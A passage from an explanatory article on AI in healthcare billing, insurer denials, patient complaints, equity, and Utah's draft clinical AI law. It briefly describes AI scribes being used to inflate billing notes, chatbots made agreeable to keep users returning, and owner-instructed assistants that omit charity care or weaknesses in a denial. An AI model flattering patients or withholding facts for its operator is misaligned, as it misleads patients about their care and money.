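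Congress could also override the state laws. The Trump administration has asked it to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Voluntary promises are weaker than state laws. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that dozens of insurers pledged in 2025 to improve prior authorization, but some declined to sign an update a year later.

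For now, a patient can use any appeal to ask the insurer who reviewed the case, what their specialty is, and whether software recommended the refusal. Some states may not require the insurer to answer the last question, but an evasive reply is worth showing to a regulator or outside reviewer.

### How hospitals use AI to bill

Hospitals use AI mainly to get paid. A program called an ambient scribe listens to a visit and writes the doctor's note, and other software turns the note into billing codes. KFF points out that this can let hospitals choose codes that pay more. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that insurers' studies estimate these tools could add billions of dollars to health costs, while the companies that make the tools blame the billing system. Both sides have money at stake. A fuller note can honestly justify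 a higher code by recording work that rushed doctors often leave out, but it can also be used dishonestly to make a simple visit look complicated.

Either way, the patient may pay more, especially if they are uninsured or haven't met their deductible. It could also weaken the previous section's method of having a patient's chatbot compare the bill with the medical notes. That method catches a charge for a drip nobody gave, but not an inflated visit level if the hospital's AI wrote a note that supports it, because the bill and the note will match. The patient's memory is then the best evidence, so they should read the note soon after the visit and ask for a correction if it describes an examination that didn't happen.

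Small hospitals may not keep up with large health systems in appealing insurers' refusals. Healthcare Brew reports that large systems have more resources for appeals, and that some experts expect independent rural hospitals to suffer more. Their patients could lose help with appeals that people in cities still have.

### What institutions do when more people object

An institution that receives more objections can make fewer bad decisions, automate its replies or make objecting harder.

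#### Fewer bad decisions

HFMA's advice to hospitals points towards the first response. It tells billing teams to explain costs early, check that their estimates are accurate and identify patients who qualify for financial help without waiting for them to apply. The finance chief of Monument Health, a health system HFMA describes, says it builds trust to tell patients that they have automatically qualified. If many hospitals did this, it would help patients who had never used a chatbot, as well as those whose chatbot had not told them about charity care. But HFMA is a trade association, and it gives no figures on how many hospitals follow its advice.

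Insurers have less reason to change, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a claim worth C. A share a of patients appeal, a share w of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer H to handle. On average, the insurer saves

C(1 − aw) − aH

Suppose a refused claim is worth $1,000 (C), each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle (H), and 80 percent of appeals succeed (w), since these refusals are wrong. If three patients in a thousand appeal, the insurer saves about $997 per refusal. If AI makes appeals ten times as common, the insurer still saves $970, and the saving falls to zero only when everybody appeals. These figures are invented, and they leave out fines, lawsuits, customers who change insurers, and honest mistakes that an insurer may be glad to fix once appeals reveal them. But they suggest that more appeals will discourage bad refusals only if each appeal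 also has some other consequence for the insurer, such as a regulator's attention.

Complaints can improve care when someone senior reads them. England's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman interviewed leaders of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. Its report *Learning from complaints* (2026) says that boards at the better trusts regularly read samples of complaints, and that some trusts use AI to look for patterns in them. The trusts described this as good practice, but no one has measured whether it reduced mistakes.

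#### More writing on both sides

Automation is most visible between insurers and hospitals, which now use AI to respond to each other's AI. Patients are starting to use it too. Vollers (2025), in *AI vs. AI*, describes Sheer Health, whose app uses AI and people to answer questions about bills and coverage for free. The company charges to fight a denied claim. Becker's reports, in *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, that the Stanford researchers studying this "arms race" also see some benefits. AI could approve simple requests automatically, fill in missing information and make appeals easier.

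Those benefits come mostly from using AI to complete a request, while using it to lengthen an argument causes most of the waste. In *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the law firm CMS (unrelated to the American agency of that name) advises organizations to find the core issues in a long AI-written complaint and reply to those rather than to every point. An institution could easily use AI to do this, reducing a patient's twelve-page letter to a few lines before anyone read it. The patient would not have chosen which points were kept, which is another reason to send one page.

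#### A higher price for objecting

The clearest evidence for the third response comes from Britain, where anyone can complain about care for free. All the trusts that PHSO interviewed said complaints were rising, by as much as 100 percent, and that more of them were AI-written. AI made some complaints clearer but made others long and inaccurate. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters dozens of pages long, with false information and bad legal arguments.

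Some trusts now warn patients about this. Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust tells them that complaints containing AI-written text may take longer to review, and that it may ask them to resubmit. It also gives useful advice, such as leaving out legal language and describing what happened and how it felt. The warning is reasonable for a letter that nobody can follow, but a grieving or exhausted person may give up rather than write it again.

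People who write their own complaints can also wait longer. PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) shows that the ombudsman considered 9,692 complaints in 2024–25, 25 percent more than two years earlier, and that the average wait for an assessment was 67 days. It lists AI as one cause, along with strained services and greater public awareness, but does not establish how much each contributed. The ombudsman fully or partly upheld 75 percent of complaints, so the rise does not seem to be made up of baseless ones. That figure is weak evidence about AI-written complaints in particular, because the ombudsman screens cases first.

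American insurers have less freedom to respond this way, because federal rules set the deadlines for appeals and limit the cost of an outside review. Hospitals have more freedom, and can avoid disputes over unpaid bills by asking for payment before treatment, as a growing number do.

### Who uses AI, and why

Younger people have used AI for health more than older people, who need more care. In KFF's June 2024 poll, a quarter of adults under 30 used chatbots for health information at least monthly, compared with 17 percent of all adults.

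KFF's May 2026 poll found that lower-income adults were more likely than others to cite cost and access problems as a reason for getting health information from AI or social media. *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine that treats patients' growing reliance on chatbots as a sign of failing access to care. Equal rates of use would therefore not mean equal benefit. A well-insured patient may use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment with a specialist who can order a scan, while a poorer patient with the same question may use it because they have no specialist to see.

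There is less evidence on education, because many studies recruited highly educated people. Nearly all the patients in the Chinese diary study had degrees, and university students tested the chatbot that explained discharge notes. But Ayre and colleagues' Australian lesson worked for adults without a university education. In the Chinese trial of short lessons on using a chatbot, though, rural residents gained less than city residents. The people in the best-known success stories, such as Hugo Campos, Liz Salmi and Matt Rosenberg, are also unusually good at research and persuasion.

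### Does AI give patients more work?

Sanjay Basu, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, sees a risk in giving AI to patients who have few doctors. His example is PreA, the Chinese chatbot that interviewed patients in the waiting room and shortened their consultations. Basu argues that the clinic became more efficient partly by shifting work to patients. If health systems spread such tools without safeguards, poorer patients might deal mainly with an algorithm while richer ones kept their time with a doctor.

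Basu calls this a potential concern and not an established result. He supports it with research showing that health information tools can widen gaps even when they help people on average, because those with more time, skill and money get more out of them. He also points to PreA's commercial side. Tencent's WeChat AI team supplied computing power and technical support, and the developers are discussing licenses and plan to make PreA a regulated medical device. (Basu has interests of his own, including stock or options in a company that serves Medicaid patients.)

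Higher-income patients in the trial reported no significant gain in how attentive the doctor seemed, which Basu treats as an early warning. But this result could also count against his view, because it means the gains came mostly from lower-income patients, the group he worries about most. Many patients also answered the questions during time they would have spent waiting anyway.

The usual reply to Basu, that people without a doctor gain the most from any help, holds mainly for problems a person can treat at home, like the rash on Campos's father. The reasoning is that a chatbot compares poorly with an unhurried doctor, but a patient who cannot get an appointment has no doctor to turn to. Such patients are rarely without other help, though, since most people can search the web. People in the Oxford experiment who did so chose where to seek care about as well as those with chatbots.

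The two positions conflict less if AI supplements care. A clinic could promise all patients an appointment of the usual length, whether or not they use its chatbot. A health system that used a chatbot to justify fewer appointments would create the two tiers Basu describes, even if every patient liked it.

### Language, disability and caregivers

More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well, and a chatbot's ability to translate a letter could matter more to them than its ability to argue. About 78 percent of Americans are open to AI translating information for patients, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Tanatarova cites. Translation quality has varied widely by language. When Breena Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency department instructions in 2021, it kept the meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish but only 55 percent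 in Armenian. Current models are much better, but they still tend to have less text to learn from in less common languages. For the consultation itself, patients should ask for a professional interpreter, whom American hospitals that take federal money must generally provide for free.

How a person writes can also change the advice a chatbot gives. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages to four language models by adding typos, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic wording, while keeping the medical facts the same. The models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to suggest that patients manage the problem at home. Those models are old, but the finding is worrying because people who type with difficulty, or in a second language, are often those who most need to see a clinician. They can reduce the risk by asking the chatbot to rewrite the message clearly,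 checking that the facts are still right, and pasting it into a new conversation.

Evidence on disabled patients is scarcer. Voice input can help someone who can't type, and a chatbot can organize a complaint for someone with dyslexia or a brain injury. If these patients are asked to complain "in your own words", they may lose the help that made it possible for them to complain at all. British law requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a patient can explain that they rely on AI to write, and ask to give their account by phone if the trust objects.

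Caregivers do much of the advocacy for people who are too ill to do it themselves. A 2025 report from AARP and the National Alliance for Caregiving counted 63 million caregivers in the United States. Rosenberg was acting for a widow and Campos for his father, which suggests that AI can be very useful to relatives. But most tools are designed as if the user were the patient. A caregiver may need formal permission to see the record, speak to the insurer or sign an appeal, and a chatbot can draft the form but can't grant the permission. It is best to arrange this while the patient can still sign. Patients with no relative or friend to help are probably the worst off, because an AI can write letters for them only if they start the conversation.

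### Whom the assistant works for

A patient usually can't see what a company has told its chatbot to do. A hospital's assistant might explain a bill accurately but never mention charity care, and an insurer's might explain a refusal accurately without pointing out the weakness in it. General chatbots have a different problem. A company that wants people to keep coming back has some reason to make its chatbot agreeable, which is a bad trait in an adviser when a patient is deciding whether to stop a medicine.

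Advertising could make this worse. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, but promised not to show them near conversations about health. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose or tailor ads, except ads for the chatbot itself. The law does not extend this protection to people asking other chatbots about physical problems such as back pain.

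Patients can test an assistant with a question its owner might not like: "How do I appeal this decision, who outside your organization can review it, and what is the best argument against you?" If the answer is vague, they should ask a chatbot from another company. Patients using a drugmaker-funded appeal service can ask a general chatbot whether a cheaper drug would work as well.

### The Patient AI Rights Initiative

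The Patient AI Rights Initiative, published in 2024 by the patient organization the Light Collective, sets out seven rights that it says AI would need to respect to serve patients: patient-led governance, an independent duty to patients, transparency, self-determination, security and privacy, a right of action, and a share in the benefits. The patient advocates Grace Cordovano, Dave deBronkart and Liz Salmi were among those who wrote it.

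The independent duty is the most demanding. It would oblige someone to act for patients, rather than for the developer or the hospital, when AI affects their care. Doctors already have such a duty, but a chatbot company usually owes its users little beyond what its terms of service and general consumer law require. A right of action would let people harmed by AI seek a remedy. The initiative has no legal force, so patients can't enforce any of this unless it is written into a law or contract.

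### Utah's draft law

Utah may adopt some of it. On November 24, 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of system:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed provider decides whether to act.
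- A directive system acts before a provider reviews the case, but it has to stay within a preapproved protocol.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or writes prescriptions, and no clinician meaningfully reviews what it does.

Companies could run the second and third kinds only under a temporary agreement with the state. One such agreement already covers a trial in which an AI renews prescriptions.

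The draft defines meaningful review unusually well. A provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to reject it. The definition excludes checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming that a form is complete, and letting the output go ahead unless someone stops it. It also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case would fail this test, but the test applies to clinical AI. Utah regulates insurers' AI under a separate law with looser wording.

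The draft would also change whom an injured patient can sue. If a system acts before a clinician reviews the action, anyone who controls the system, including the developer, would count as a health care provider for malpractice purposes, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This addresses a complaint from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which told the Utah office that companies market "AI doctors" while trying to avoid a doctor's liability. A clinician who relied on a wrong output would have some protection, but only if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The American Medical Association also wants doctors, developers and health care organizations each to be held responsible for their own part, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

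Liability may also affect how doctors respond to AI that disagrees with them. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults judged an invented case in which a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient. That share was 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed, but 48.8 percent when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The experiment involved a hospital's AI, not a patient's chatbot, but a doctor who receives a specific written warning from a patient may have similar reasons to record why they rejected it.

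The draft would require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, according to Tanatarova. Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, who must review its output and who is responsible when it fails. They also could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of coverage or payment, which would help prevent the two-tier service Basu fears.

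The draft has no bill number yet, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Federal policy is moving the other way. From December 28, certified record systems will no longer have to show how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs, so Utah's hospitals would have to get that information directly from the developers.
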